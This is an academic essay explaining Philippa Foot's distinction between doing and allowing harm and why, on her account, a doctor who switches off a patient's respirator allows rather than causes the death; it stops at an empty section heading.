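# Philippa Foot on Initiating and Allowing Harm, and Why Withdrawing Life Support Counts as Allowing

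## The question Foot was trying to answer

Philippa Foot (1920–2010) was a British moral philosopher who invented the trolley problem and who, between 1967 and 1985, worked out an account of the difference between doing harm and allowing it. On her account, people do harm when they start the chain of events that leads to it or keep that chain going, and they allow harm when they only let a chain already under way run its course. Her account therefore classes a doctor who turns off a patient's life support as allowing the patient's death.

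Two patients, Anna and Ben, have the same disease, which is slowly destroying the nerves that work their breathing muscles. Anna refuses a respirator, so her doctor never connects one, and she dies. Ben accepts a respirator, lives on it for some months, and then asks his doctor to take it away. The doctor does, and Ben dies too. Both death certificates would list the same disease, but only Ben's death follows something a doctor did, which raises the question of whether his doctor killed him.

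A respirator (doctors now usually say "ventilator") does the work of the breathing muscles. A dozen or more times a minute, it pushes air, often with extra oxygen, into the lungs through a tube or mask and then lets it flow out. It keeps the patient alive without curing the disease. When it stops, patients who can breathe on their own continue to do so. In those who can't, blood oxygen falls and carbon dioxide builds up, the brain begins to fail within minutes, and the heart stops soon afterwards. Patients who can breathe a little may live for hours or days.

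The answer matters because doctors have long treated killing a patient as forbidden and letting a patient die as sometimes acceptable. The American Medical Association's policy in the 1970s condemned mercy killing but permitted doctors to "cease or omit" treatment and let a terminally ill patient die. If turning off a respirator is killing, then on the traditional view Anna's doctor may do as she asks but Ben's doctor may not. Ben would have lost the right to refuse the machine by agreeing to try it. Doctors would also have a reason not to try it on patients with doubtful prospects, since they could never withdraw it. If turning it off is letting die, the two doctors are in the same position. Some philosophers think the question matters less than this, because they consider killing and letting die morally equivalent.

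### The terms

In ordinary speech, to kill someone is to bring about their death, and to let someone die is to not prevent a death one could have prevented. These words are good enough for most purposes, but they are not always precise. In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), Foot points out that a person who has someone killed hasn't strictly killed anybody, though doing so seems morally the same as killing.

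An act is something a person does, and an omission is a person's not doing something. Foot held that this distinction differs from the one between killing and letting die. Her counterexample is an actor who fails to turn up for a performance. We would say that he spoiled the performance, not that he allowed it to be spoiled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's example of allowing harm by an act, in which a benefactor lets a starving child die by phoning an attorney to cancel a regular payment. Not everyone accepts these examples, and Warren Quinn, who otherwise followed Foot in much of this, built his own account on the contrast between action and inaction.

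In medicine, a doctor withholds a life-sustaining treatment by not starting it and withdraws it by stopping it. Everyone agrees that Anna's doctor withholds treatment and Ben's doctor withdraws it, but people disagree about whether withdrawing is killing, letting die, or sometimes one and sometimes the other.

In *Euthanasia*, Foot (1977) complains that if euthanasia is just "bringing about a quiet and easy death", as the dictionary defines it, a murderer who drugged his victim first could claim to have performed it. Hitler's officials exploited the same looseness when they gave the name to a programme that gassed some 275,000 people. Foot defines euthanasia as choosing death, by act or omission, for the sake of the person who is to die. It is voluntary if the person wants to die, and nonvoluntary if we can't tell what the person wants or the person can't be said to have wishes on the matter.

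Active euthanasia is then killing a patient for the patient's own good, such as by lethal injection, and passive euthanasia is letting the patient die for the same reason. The American philosopher James Rachels made this distinction famous in a 1975 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In a later chapter with the same title, *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, he defined the passive kind as refraining from doing anything to keep the patient alive. That definition fits Anna's doctor better than Ben's, who did do something. Foot nevertheless classed turning off a respirator as passive, with the proviso "if euthanasia were in question". It may not be in question, since a doctor who disconnects Ben because he has refused further treatment need not be choosing death for him, and may well wish that Ben had decided otherwise.

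### Double effect, and why Foot looked elsewhere

Foot studied at Somerville College, Oxford, taught there until 1969, and held a post at the University of California, Los Angeles, from 1976. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview published by Voorhoeve (2009), she recalled turning to medical ethics because it was "very much in demand" at a time when she couldn't yet find a general basis for morality. She left the field in the mid-1980s, once she saw how to approach that larger question. Foot, an atheist, also described arguing almost daily for years with Elizabeth Anscombe, a strict Catholic and a colleague at Somerville. Their friendship is useful background to *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967), which takes up a principle that Catholic writers used and most of their critics thought was sophistry.

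According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to bring about a harm that one foresees but does not intend, even when it would be wrong to bring about the same harm intentionally, as an end or as a means. The name refers to the two effects an action may have, one the agent aims at and one the agent foresees but does not want.

Frances Kamm, writing in the *Boston Review*, describes the usual medical example, in which a doctor gives morphine to relieve pain, knowing it will also hasten death. The doctor would give it even if it didn't. Death is a side effect, not the doctor's goal. Kamm adds that this is still a killing, since the drug causes the death, so a doctor can kill without intending to.

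In 1967 the argument over the doctrine of double effect was mostly about abortion. Defenders of the doctrine said that a surgeon may remove a pregnant woman's womb, foreseeing that the fetus will die, but may not crush the skull of a child in labour to save the mother, because that would be intending the child's death. Many people outside the Church found this absurd, because they didn't see why the method should matter if the surgeon may bring about the child's death.

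Foot had once found the case for the doctrine of double effect conclusive, and she explains its appeal with two stories. In the first, a mob will kill five hostages unless a judge finds a culprit for some crime, and the judge can save them by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the second, the driver of a runaway tram can steer it away from a track where five men are working and onto a track where there is one. Either act would save five people and kill one, yet most of us think the driver should turn the tram and are appalled at the judge. On the doctrine's account, the difference is that the judge needs the innocent man's death and would have to have him killed some other way if the hanging failed, whereas the driver has no use for the death of the man on the track and would not kill him if he survived.

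Foot came to think that the doctrine of double effect got its appeal from a different distinction, between what we do and what we allow. Its defenders tended to treat the two distinctions as one, as though we intend whatever we do and only foresee whatever we allow. But a man who wants his rival dead can deliberately allow him to die, and the tram driver kills the man on the track without intending his death.

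To see which distinction explained our judgments, Foot needed a case where the two gave different answers. Suppose a hospital could save five patients by making a certain gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom nobody can move. His death would be only a side effect that helped no one, so the doctrine seems to give no more reason to object here than when doctors withhold a scarce drug from one patient who needs the whole supply and give it to five who need a fifth each. Yet withholding the drug seems right and making the gas seems wrong. Nobody intends the death in either case, but the hospital would be injuring a man in order to help others, while the doctors with the drug are only choosing whom to help.

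I find this persuasive as far as it goes, though it rests on sharing her verdicts.

Anscombe, replying in the same issue of the *Oxford Review*, disagreed with Foot about the drug case. She thought a doctor who gave the whole dose to the single patient would wrong none of the other five. But she agreed that the doctor may give it to the five, which is all Foot needs for her contrast with the gas case.

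We can't tell from the doctors' intentions whether Ben's doctor killed him, because either doctor might hope for the patient's death or merely foresee it. To find out, we need an account of doing and allowing.

### The papers from 1967 to 1985

Foot's 1967 essay doesn't quite supply an analysis of the distinction between initiating and allowing harm. As Bernard Williams observed, she was less interested there in analysing it than in organising a range of moral beliefs around it. She developed the analysis over five papers.

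- "The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect" (1967) separates two kinds of allowing, forbearing to prevent something and removing an obstacle that was holding it back. It also contrasts the duty not to injure people with the duty to help them.
- "Euthanasia" (1977) brings in the respirator. Foot says that turning one off is no different from deciding not to start it, and she ties the two duties to two virtues, justice and charity.
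- "Killing, Letting Die, and Euthanasia: A Reply to Holly Smith Goldman" (1981) is a short piece in the journal *Analysis*. Foot later cited it in support of the point that doing and allowing can differ morally even when the allowing is deliberate. It may be wrong to take away a possession that only harms its owner, yet reasonable to refuse to get it back once it is slipping from his grasp.
- "Killing and Letting Die" (1984) has the fullest statement. Foot drops the word "killing" for a term of her own, "the agent" of a harm, meaning the person who originates or sustains the sequence of events that leads to it.
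- "Morality, Action, and Outcome" (1985) defends the distinction between doing and allowing alongside the one between aiming at a result and foreseeing it.

Foot partly retreats in that last paper. By 1985, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) notes, she was defending a version of double effect herself. Muir (2001), in *A Defence of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, traces the change to a case already in the 1967 essay, in which we refuse food to a beggar because we want his body for medical research. We only allow him to die, but it is still wrong. So Foot ended up with two distinctions where she had hoped to rely mostly on one. The beggar case also matters for life support, since a doctor can turn off a respirator for bad reasons.

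### The philosophers who saw no difference

Foot's 1984 paper opposes the view that it makes no moral difference in itself whether someone dies because of what we do or because of what we fail to do. She names three philosophers who hold it: Rachels, who argued for it in discussing euthanasia; Michael Tooley, in his writings on abortion; and Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, a series of lectures at Oxford. As she reports their view, other factors do matter, such as our motives and what we would have had to sacrifice to act otherwise, and these often accompany killing or letting die. When those factors are the same, the difference between killing and letting die has no moral significance.

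Rachels called this the Equivalence Thesis. It holds that the bare fact that one act is a killing and another a letting die never makes one worse than the other. Other differences can, such as the wishes of the patient or family, or the amount of pain involved. He argued for the thesis with two stories that he made as alike as he could. In one, a villain drowns a child in a bath, and in the other, a villain watches a child drown in a bath. Rachels asked whether the villain who watches is any better.

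Rachels also thought that the traditional view hurts patients. Suppose a man with incurable throat cancer is in pain that his doctors can no longer control, and he asks to die. The doctors could give him a lethal injection now, stop treatment, in which case he would die in about a day, or continue treatment and keep him alive for five days. The traditional view permits stopping treatment and forbids the injection, although the reason for not prolonging his life is his pain and the injection would spare him more of it. Rachels concluded that active and passive euthanasia are either both acceptable or both unacceptable. He favored accepting both, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

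The thesis applies well beyond hospitals. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels argued that our duty not to let distant people starve is as strong as our duty not to kill them. Foot opens her 1984 paper with the same comparison, between failing to send food and sending poisoned food, and finds it extremely implausible that the two are equally bad.

On Bennett's analysis, very roughly, you make something happen if most of the ways you could have behaved would not have led to it, and you let it happen if most of them would. If you pour salt on a slug, you make it die, because almost anything else you might have done would have left it alive. If you leave it in the path of a car, you let it die. If the distinction is no more than this, it is hard to see why anyone should care about it morally, and Bennett thought that it had no moral weight of its own. His test also seems to separate our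 two doctors. Almost anything else Ben's doctor might have done at that moment would have left him breathing, so the doctor made him die, while Anna's doctor let her die. Foot needs an analysis that puts both doctors on the same side of the distinction and gives us some reason to care which side that is.

The second requirement is harder to meet, for a reason Rachels saw. A physician, J. Russell Elkinton, had written that a patient whose respirator is turned off dies from the underlying disease and not from the act. Rachels replied that this proves little even if it is true. Doctors are supposed to save patients when they can, so the fact that a disease caused the death does not generally excuse them. And where death is no worse for the patient than going on living, the usual reason for not wanting to cause it no longer applies. Foot could accept the first half of that reply, because she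 never held that allowing a death is always permissible, or always better than causing one. She claimed that in some circumstances we may let someone die though we may not kill them.

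## Foot's four ways of being related to a harmful sequence

Foot's account can be used as a procedure, though she never set it out as one. The first step is to identify the harm. The second is to find the chain of events that led to it, which she calls a sequence, or a fatal sequence if someone died. The third is to ask how the person's conduct relates to that sequence. People do the harm if they start the sequence (initiating) or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped (sustaining). They allow the harm if they could stop the sequence but don't (forbearing to prevent), or if they remove something that was holding it back (enabling).

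### Naming the harm and finding the sequence

To decide how someone is related to a harmful sequence, we have to consider a particular harm. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines a king who stops his queen from choking and, at the same moment, stabs her in the thigh. She is better off than she would have been without him, and she was already facing something much worse than a flesh wound, but he still stabbed her. Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, concludes that we should ask about the wound rather than the queen's overall welfare. The choking was already under way, but nothing was about to wound her leg before the king stabbed her.

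Fiona Woollard, whose work develops Foot's account, also suggests that two harms are the same if they make the same facts true of the victim. On this view, a stab in the knee and a stab in the foot are different harms, but a stab from Alan is the same harm as a stab from Bryan if the wounds match.

To identify the harmful sequence, Foot relies in her 1984 paper on our ordinary practice of saying what someone died of, as coroners do. Many things have to be true for a man to die of poisoning on a particular day, including that he was thirsty and that nobody knocked the glass over, but the coroner gives only poisoning as the cause of death. Once we have identified that course of events, we can ask who started it.

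The relevant sequence is the one that actually led to the harm, even if another would otherwise have led to it. Frances Howard-Snyder illustrates this with a case in which an assassin named Sassan is about to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching from across the street and will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan shoots without hesitating, and Victor dies. In Woollard's version, Baxter's bullet would have killed Victor at the same instant and with the same kind of wounds.

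By Woollard's rule, then, Victor was under threat of exactly this harm before Sassan did anything. Sassan still initiated the sequence that killed Victor, which ran from Sassan's trigger to the bullet to Victor's death. Another sequence would have run from Baxter's trigger, but it never started. Distinguishing these sequences avoids a mistake in how people often summarise Foot, as holding that you merely allow a harm if the victim was already under threat of it. That summary wrongly implies that Sassan allowed Victor to die, even though he shot him.

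Howard-Snyder used the case as an objection to Bennett's test. Almost anything Sassan might have done would have ended with Victor dead, so by that test Sassan let Victor die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bennett replied that we need to explain Victor's death at that particular time, and that most of Sassan's alternatives would have delayed it. But we can suppose that Baxter would have killed Victor as close to that time as we like.

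In a later survey, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard blames the assumption that whoever does or allows a harm must make a difference to whether it happens. Suppose Baxter is going to kill Victor, and he has a bulletproof shield and Sassan cannot stop him. If Sassan shoots Victor first, Sassan kills him, even though Victor would have died anyway. If Sassan made a daisy chain instead, Baxter would kill Victor.

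This matters in medicine, where patients are often dying already. A doctor who gives a lethal injection to someone who would have died of a disease that afternoon has initiated a fatal sequence, because the drug killed the patient before the disease could.

Sometimes we can't pick out a single sequence that led to the harm. Foot borrows an example from the lawyers, in which a man sets off into the desert after one enemy has bored a hole in his water barrel and another has filled it with brine. He dies of thirst. Without the hole he would have had a barrel of brine, and without the brine he would have had an empty barrel. We can't say that one plot killed him and the other was only a backup, as we can with the two assassins, because both enemies ruined the same barrel.

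Foot puts the case aside. She thinks the idea of a fatal sequence is sound even if we can't always find just one, and she expects it to be somewhat vague in strange situations, where we are also unsure what to say morally. The first point seems fair, but the second doesn't fit the desert case very well, since few of us are morally uncertain about the two enemies. Still, one odd case does little damage by itself. The problem would be more serious if the sequence were hard to identify in ordinary cases of giving and stopping care, as some critics think it is.

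### The four relations

To initiate a sequence is to set it going. Foot says that if a man dies because you poisoned his drink or shot him, you are the agent of his death. Sending poisoned food to people in a famine also initiates a harmful sequence. You can initiate such a sequence without wanting the harm. In 1967 Foot compared merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous with out-of-work gravediggers who might hand out the same oil to create orders for graves. The merchants wanted only money, while the gravediggers would want people to die, but both would have started a sequence that killed people.

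Forbearing to prevent requires a sequence that is already under way and a person who could step in but doesn't. Foot's examples are letting a leaking tap run when you could turn it off, letting an animal starve when you could feed it, and letting someone walk into a trap when you could shout a warning. If you can't reach the tap, you aren't allowing it to leak in this sense. Foot also leaves out the sense of "allow" in which parents allow a child to stay up late, because giving permission takes authority, which no one needs in order to let a tap run.

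A sequence can be under way with little outward sign. You can see a tap dripping, but an animal that missed its breakfast may seem perfectly all right while its body uses up its reserves, which will kill it unless someone brings food.

Forbearing to prevent harm can still be wrong. Foot says that a man can murder his child or his aged relatives by letting them starve, just as he can by poisoning them. So her classification describes how a person was involved in a death, but not whether that involvement was wrong.

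Enabling is removing an obstacle that was holding back a train of events. Foot's examples are pulling out a plug and allowing the water to flow, opening a door and allowing an animal to get out, and giving someone money and so allowing him to get back on his feet. The last outcome is not a harm, and the relations hold for good and neutral outcomes as well as bad ones. This is one reason Woollard prefers to speak of sequences rather than threats. Enabling normally requires an act.

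The standard source for sustaining is a footnote to Foot's 1985 paper, "Morality, Action, and Outcome". Foot writes that a person sometimes doesn't start a sequence but does "keep it going when it would otherwise have come to an end". Such a person initiates a new stage of the sequence.

Woollard illustrates this with a case in which a rockslide has sent a heavy round rock rolling down a tunnel toward a fork. A man is trapped in one branch and the other is empty, and the rock could go either way. Jones, standing above, reaches through a hole and pushes the rock into the man's branch, where it crushes him. Jones didn't start the rock rolling, but it would be strange to say that he only let it hit the man.

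As told, the story doesn't quite match the footnote, because without Jones the rock would have gone on rolling, possibly into the empty fork and possibly into the man. Later in the paper Woollard describes a version that fits better, in which Jones gives a rolling ball the extra momentum it needs to kill. In a note, she also considers uncertain outcomes, such as a rock that had a fifty per cent chance of killing the man anyway. She thinks that in most such cases a person who makes the outcome certain has done the harm, but that it depends on how uncertain the outcome was and on whether the person made it certain or only prevented something else from making it uncertain.

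Sustaining and enabling are easy to mix up, because in both the sequence would have stopped if the person had stayed away. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards an empty tent. If it is slowing to a stop and you shove it onward, you sustain the sequence. If it is about to hit a wall and you knock down the wall, you enable the sequence. On Foot's account, you destroy the tent in the first case but only allow its destruction in the second.

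The harm usually depends on what you did in all four relations, including forbearing to prevent, where it depends on your not stepping in. So that dependence can't be the difference. Woollard proposes asking whether the person's conduct is part of the sequence. The shove is part of the sequence that flattens the tent. Knocking down the wall removes something that would have stopped the boulder, but does nothing to the boulder itself.

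This identifies what initiating and sustaining have in common, which Foot had not quite done, and explains why she groups enabling with forbearing to prevent. It is also easy to apply in clear cases. But Woollard admits that it doesn't settle what makes one condition part of a sequence and another only something the sequence needed to continue, so she thinks Foot's account is promising but incomplete. Among other additions, she suggests that removing an obstacle sometimes counts as doing harm, depending on whose obstacle it was.

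### What changed between 1967 and 1985

In 1967 Foot described both ways of allowing harm but used only forbearing to prevent. She mentioned enabling, with the plug and the door as examples, but didn't need it for her argument. The scarce drug and the other rescue cases in that essay involve failing to help people rather than removing an obstacle.

In 1967 Foot said little about what doing a harm consists of. She thought we bring about many things without either doing or allowing them, such as a man's death when we get him to go to sea in a leaky boat.

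The 1984 paper completes the account by adding that, once we have the fatal sequence, we can "go on to ask who initiated it". Foot holds that a person is responsible as agent for a sequence he originates, and only allows one that began without him and that he leaves to continue. Enabling no longer needs separate treatment, because someone who removes an obstacle to a sequence he didn't originate also counts as allowing it. This is the conclusion Foot wants about withdrawing a respirator.

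If doing harm meant only initiating a harmful sequence, though, too many people would count as allowing harm. Jones didn't initiate the rockslide, so Jones would have allowed the man's death, like a bystander who saw the rock coming and did nothing. A poisoner who finds that someone else has given the victim slightly too little poison, and adds enough to kill, would also have allowed the death. Foot thinks that harm we allow is often easier to justify than harm we do, so pushing a rock at someone would be easier to justify if somebody else had started it moving.

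Woollard presents sustaining as the 1985 remedy for this problem. Foot does explain it there, but she had already used the word in the 1984 paper, where she twice describes agency as "originating or sustaining" a harmful sequence. She gives no example of sustaining in that paper, and when she states the test she asks only about initiating. She also mentions, as a problem she won't pursue, sequences that would have "run out harmlessly" if somebody hadn't done something. The slowing boulder and the boulder heading for the wall are both sequences of this kind. The footnote resolves the slowing boulder case by treating the shove as the start of a new stage.

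Pushing a rock into one fork of a tunnel is also rather like steering a runaway tram onto another track, which Foot treats as a special case when she discusses what is permitted.

### Why this isn't the difference between acts and omissions

Foot denied that people always do harm by acting and allow it by omitting to act. Her counterexample was an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up. Her procedure gives some support to saying that he does harm, since nothing was on its way to spoiling the performance until he failed to arrive. Woollard suggests that we can think of his omission as initiating a very short sequence.

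The example of the actor is weaker than it looks. Bennett pointed out in his 1980 lectures that whether we say you killed a houseplant by not watering it depends largely on whether watering it was your job. The same seems to be true of the actor. Suppose a woman in the audience happens to know his part and stays in her seat. She also omits to go on stage, and the play would have gone ahead if she had, but nobody would say that she spoiled it. The difference is that he was supposed to be there. If that is why we say he spoiled the play, we have used a judgment about his duty to decide what he did, whereas Foot hopes to explain some of our duties in terms of what we do and what we allow.

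The reverse combination, in which somebody allows a harm by acting, matters more for life support. The best-known test of it is a set of three short stories in Bennett's lectures about a man called John and a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. Bennett later named the stories Push, Kick and Stayback.

- In Push, the vehicle is standing still. John pushes it, and it rolls over the edge.
- In Kick, the vehicle is already rolling towards a rock that would stop it. John kicks the rock away, and the vehicle rolls over the edge.
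- In Stayback, the vehicle is already rolling and there is a rock nearby. John could put the rock in its way but doesn't, and the vehicle rolls over the edge.

Everyone agrees that John destroys the vehicle in Push and lets it go over the cliff in Stayback, but they disagree about Kick. On Foot's account, Kick belongs with Stayback, because the vehicle was on its way to the cliff and John only removed an obstacle. Bennett groups Kick with Push. He asks whether the vehicle went over because of something John did or something he didn't do, and in Kick it was something he did.

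Bennett makes this precise. Suppose we know everything about the slope, the vehicle and the rock, and want to know the least about John that would tell us what happens to the vehicle. In Stayback, it is enough to know that he doesn't put the rock in the way. In Kick, knowing that he doesn't dance a jig and doesn't join the army wouldn't tell us, so we need to know something he does.

Putting Foot's distinction together with the distinction between acts and omissions gives four combinations.

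| | By an act | By an omission |
|---|---|---|
| **Doing harm** | Pushing the vehicle so that it rolls off the cliff (Push) | Failing to turn up for a performance, and so spoiling it |
| **Allowing harm** | Kicking away the rock that would have stopped the vehicle (Kick) | Not putting a rock in the vehicle's way (Stayback) |

The top left and bottom right cells are uncontroversial. If Bennett is right about Kick and the actor isn't a good example, the other two cells either need new examples or are empty, and Foot's distinction may be no different from the one she set aside.

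Bennett later read Foot in a way that makes John's kick count as doing. On his reading, a threat is independent of a person if the harm would probably occur, given the surroundings, without the person exercising his agency at all. In Kick, the rock stops the vehicle if John does nothing, so there is no independent threat. Woollard objects that this can't be what Foot meant, because Foot explicitly counts removing an obstacle as allowing. In her view, Bennett has left out sequences, which were the point of Foot's account. In Push, John's push is part of the sequence that carries the vehicle over the cliff. In Kick, he acts on the rock, and the vehicle then does what any vehicle on that slope would do with nothing in its way.

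That shows that Bennett's reading is wrong, but not that Foot is right about Kick. Ordinary speech supports her, since Bennett himself said that most people would describe John as letting the vehicle go in Kick, just as he does in Stayback. Bennett saw this as a flaw in the word "let", because he wanted a distinction that rested on something clear and objective. He didn't trust intuitions about removing obstacles unless someone could say what they were intuitions of.

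Bennett's example was the respirator. He thought people describe pulling the plug as letting the patient die because they see the death as tending or straining to happen and the person at the plug as merely clearing its path. He could find nothing in the objective world that both corresponded to this and deserved any weight in his moral thinking, though he allowed that somebody might show him otherwise. In the vehicle case, we can at least point to the fact that it was rolling before John got there. For a patient on a respirator, the corresponding fact would have to be that the disease was already present.

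## Why turning off a respirator counts as allowing

When Foot's procedure is applied to Ben, the harm is his death. The sequence that led to it was the progression of his disease, which weakened his breathing muscles until they couldn't move enough air to keep him alive. He would have died then if his doctors hadn't connected him to a respirator. The disease kept destroying nerves during the months he spent on the respirator.

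Ben's doctor didn't initiate this sequence, because the disease began without him. He didn't sustain it either, because switching off a machine does nothing to Ben's nerves or muscles that would keep the sequence going when it was dying out. He removed the thing that was holding it back. Foot's 1967 essay calls this enabling, one of her two kinds of allowing. Her closest example is pulling out a plug and letting the water flow. The plug was already keeping the water in, as the respirator was already keeping Ben alive, whereas the rock that John kicks away in Bennett's story hadn't stopped anything yet.

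A rough way to check that the fatal sequence comes from the disease and not from the switch is to consider a patient who can breathe unaided. If a doctor disconnects this patient, he goes on breathing, so the difference in outcome lies in the patients' nerves and muscles. The check can mislead, though. Peanuts are harmless to most people, but anyone who slips them into the food of a person with a severe allergy has started the sequence that kills him. Foot mentions this sort of difficulty in 1984, when she lists sequences "which would have been harmless but for special circumstances" among the problems for her account. The two cases still differ in one respect, since the person with the allergy was well until he was given the peanuts, while Ben was already failing to breathe when he was put on the respirator.

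Ben's doctor still made a difference, because Ben would have lived longer if the doctor had left the machine on. In 1977 Foot defined an act of euthanasia broadly enough to include choosing not to act, as long as the choice, together with the circumstances, was enough to produce the death. In that sense the choices of Anna's doctor and Ben's doctor were equally effective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bronner (2018) distinguishes this broad sense of causing a death from a narrower one, in which people cause what they do but not what they allow. He thinks the rule against causing patients' deaths uses the narrower sense. The encyclopedia adds that it is unclear how to define that sense. Foot would say that people cause a death in the narrow sense when they initiate or sustain the sequence that leads to it.

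### Changing the details

We can see what the verdict depends on by changing the story a little at a time. Suppose first that the doctor never connects the respirator, as in Anna's case. The same disease kills in the same way, and the doctor forbears to prevent it.

Suppose Ben's respirator runs on a battery. A doctor who lets it run down, with a charger within reach, also forbears to prevent the death. If a storm has cut the power and the hospital has no spare battery, the doctor doesn't allow the death in Foot's sense, because he can't intervene. If he unplugs the machine in the morning and the battery runs out that night, he has still removed the obstacle, though the effect is delayed.

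A lethal injection initiates a new sequence, even if the doctor leaves the respirator running. Ben's lungs are still filling with air when the drug stops his heart, and his disease plays no part in killing him.

The variant hardest to distinguish from a withdrawal is one in which the doctor switches off the respirator and Ben unexpectedly goes on breathing. The doctor, still wanting to spare him a long decline, holds a pillow over his face. Ben dies from lack of oxygen, just as he would have if his muscles had failed, but they hadn't. Nothing was suffocating him until the doctor used the pillow, so it would be wrong to describe the pillow as removing an obstacle to suffocation, namely the air.

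Foot discusses never starting a respirator, turning one off, and not restarting one that has to be turned on each morning. The verdicts on the battery and the pillow follow from her account, though she doesn't mention either.

| What the doctor does | Act or omission | What the patient dies of | Relation to the fatal sequence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never connects the respirator | Omission | The disease | Forbears to prevent | Allows |
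| Switches it off | Act | The disease | Enables | Allows |
| Doesn't restart a respirator that needs turning on each morning | Omission | The disease | Forbears to prevent | Allows |
| Lets the battery run out | Omission | The disease | Forbears to prevent | Allows |
| Gives a lethal injection | Act | The drug | Initiates | Does |
| Smothers a patient who breathes unaided | Act | Suffocation | Initiates | Does |

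Some of the acts in these cases count as doing harm and others as allowing it. Foot needs this to say that a doctor can allow a death by acting. But all the omissions count as allowing harm, so the cases don't support her other claim, that people can also do harm by omission.

### The respirator that needs turning on each morning

Foot mentions the morning respirator in half a sentence of her 1984 paper, while explaining why the difference between acts and omissions isn't the distinction she is drawing. Her reason is that a machine of this kind "would not change the moral problems" that ordinary respirators already raise.

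Suppose a hospital has ordinary respirators and others that stop every night and must be restarted each morning. Doctors end treatment on an ordinary machine by switching it off, and on the other kind by not restarting it. If killing were a matter of acting and letting die a matter of omitting to act, the doctors would kill a patient on the ordinary machine but let a patient on the other kind die. The hospital could then avoid killing patients when it ended treatment by buying only machines that stop every night. It is hard to believe that the choice of equipment could matter so much.

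The example alone shows only that ending treatment should be classified the same way for both machines, not that it counts as allowing. Someone who thinks that switching off a respirator is killing could say that leaving the morning machine off is also killing, by omission.

In this example, leaving the machine off on the patient's first morning is the same as what Anna's doctor did, and hardly anyone would call it killing. Leaving it off on the hundredth morning would be the same omission, and the disease would kill the patient in the same way. If the hundredth morning is like the first, and switching off an ordinary machine is like leaving this one off on the hundredth morning, then switching off is like never connecting the patient. Foot doesn't set out this argument, but she had asserted its conclusion in 1977.

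An opponent would probably object at the second morning. By then the doctors have taken on the patient's care and he is relying on them, so he may well have a claim to the next day's treatment that he didn't have before. That claim would affect what the doctors owe him, but not what is killing him. However, what people owe each other sometimes affects which word we use, as it did with the actor who spoiled the play by staying at home. An opponent could say that doctors who abandon a patient in their care likewise kill him.

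### Foot's two explanations

Foot wrote little about the respirator, and she explained her verdict differently in different papers. The 1967 essay describes enabling but doesn't mention respirators. The papers of 1977 and 1984 discuss the respirator but don't call its removal "enabling". Commentators have applied the 1967 idea of enabling to the respirator. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard writes that Foot "seems to classify" all such cases as enablings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view that every removal of a barrier is an allowing is commonly seen as following Foot, and Rickless (2011) defends it. This is a fair inference, since the 1967 definition fits the respirator well, but it makes Foot's position look more uniform than it was.

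In 1977 Foot asked which acts the right to life rules out. She thought the right mainly protects people from interference, such as being shot. Although disconnecting a patient also looks like interference, she argued that ending a course of treatment differs from "other interference in a man's life", particularly if the people who end it are responsible for giving it. She said we could then speak of the disconnection as killing the man, or of the hospital as allowing him to die. The disconnection looks like killing if we consider only the moment when someone throws the switch, but over the whole course of treatment, the hospital helped the man for a time and then stopped.

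This could be called the treatment explanation, because it depends on who provides the care and who ends it. Foot's 1984 explanation could be called the sequence explanation, because it depends on what is killing the patient. She grants there that turning off a respirator might be called "killing", but she sees no moral difference between doing so and letting the patient die. This is one of her reasons for speaking of "the agent" of a harm instead. In 1977 she had treated turning off a respirator as an exception, a killing that the duty of non-interference doesn't rule out, but she no longer needs the exception once she drops the word "killing".

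Foot begins with the judgment that turning off a respirator is morally like letting someone die, and then looks for an account that fits it. So her account can't be evidence for the judgment, at least for readers who didn't already share it. The account would gain some support if it also worked in cases she hadn't used to build it.

The two explanations give the same answer about Ben, since his illness is killing him and the people who end his treatment are the people who gave it. To see which one explains why ending his treatment counts as allowing, we need a case where they give different answers. One is the outsider who pulls the plug, where the sequence seems to be the same as before but the outsider is not part of the treatment. Another is an ordinary operation. Before many kinds of surgery, an anaesthetist gives the patient a drug that paralyses the breathing muscles, and a respirator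 breathes for the patient until the drug wears off. Suppose the anaesthetist turns off the respirator halfway through, and the patient dies.

Nobody would say that the anaesthetist merely let this patient die, and the sequence explanation accounts for this. Foot says that a sequence we allow to continue must be "something that did not start by our agency", but the anaesthetist started this one by giving the drug that stopped the patient's breathing. The treatment explanation, taken alone, seems to group this case with Ben's, because the same person began and ended the treatment. But Foot never claimed that being in charge of the treatment was enough to make a withdrawal passive. She was describing doctors who had decided that a patient should be allowed to die, which already assumes that something else is killing him.

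The treatment explanation has another weakness. It says that some people are responsible for a treatment and so may end it without interfering in the patient's life, which is already a claim about their rights and duties. *Killing, letting die and euthanasia*, an article critical of Foot's treatment of euthanasia, argues more generally that whether we call a case killing or letting die depends partly on what we already think of it morally. If so, it is only trivially true that the distinction matters morally. This objection seriously weakens an account that begins with who is in charge. It is less of a problem for the sequence explanation, because an anaesthetic drug or a failing nerve is the same whatever anyone thinks of the doctor.

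Even so, Foot never gave up the idea that the doctor withdraws help. In *Life and Death*, a later review in the London Review of Books, she criticised Rachels for discussing the wrong distinction and said the right one was between originating a harm and failing to bring aid. Pressing a switch doesn't naturally count as failing to bring aid unless we see the running respirator as aid that the doctors are still giving, hour by hour, and the switch as the way they stop. That is close to what she said in 1977. Perhaps the best reading is that she needed both ideas. The sequence explains why the patient's death doesn't originate with the doctor, and the treatment explains why ending it looks like ceasing to help him rather than attacking him.

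### The sick man attached to someone else's body

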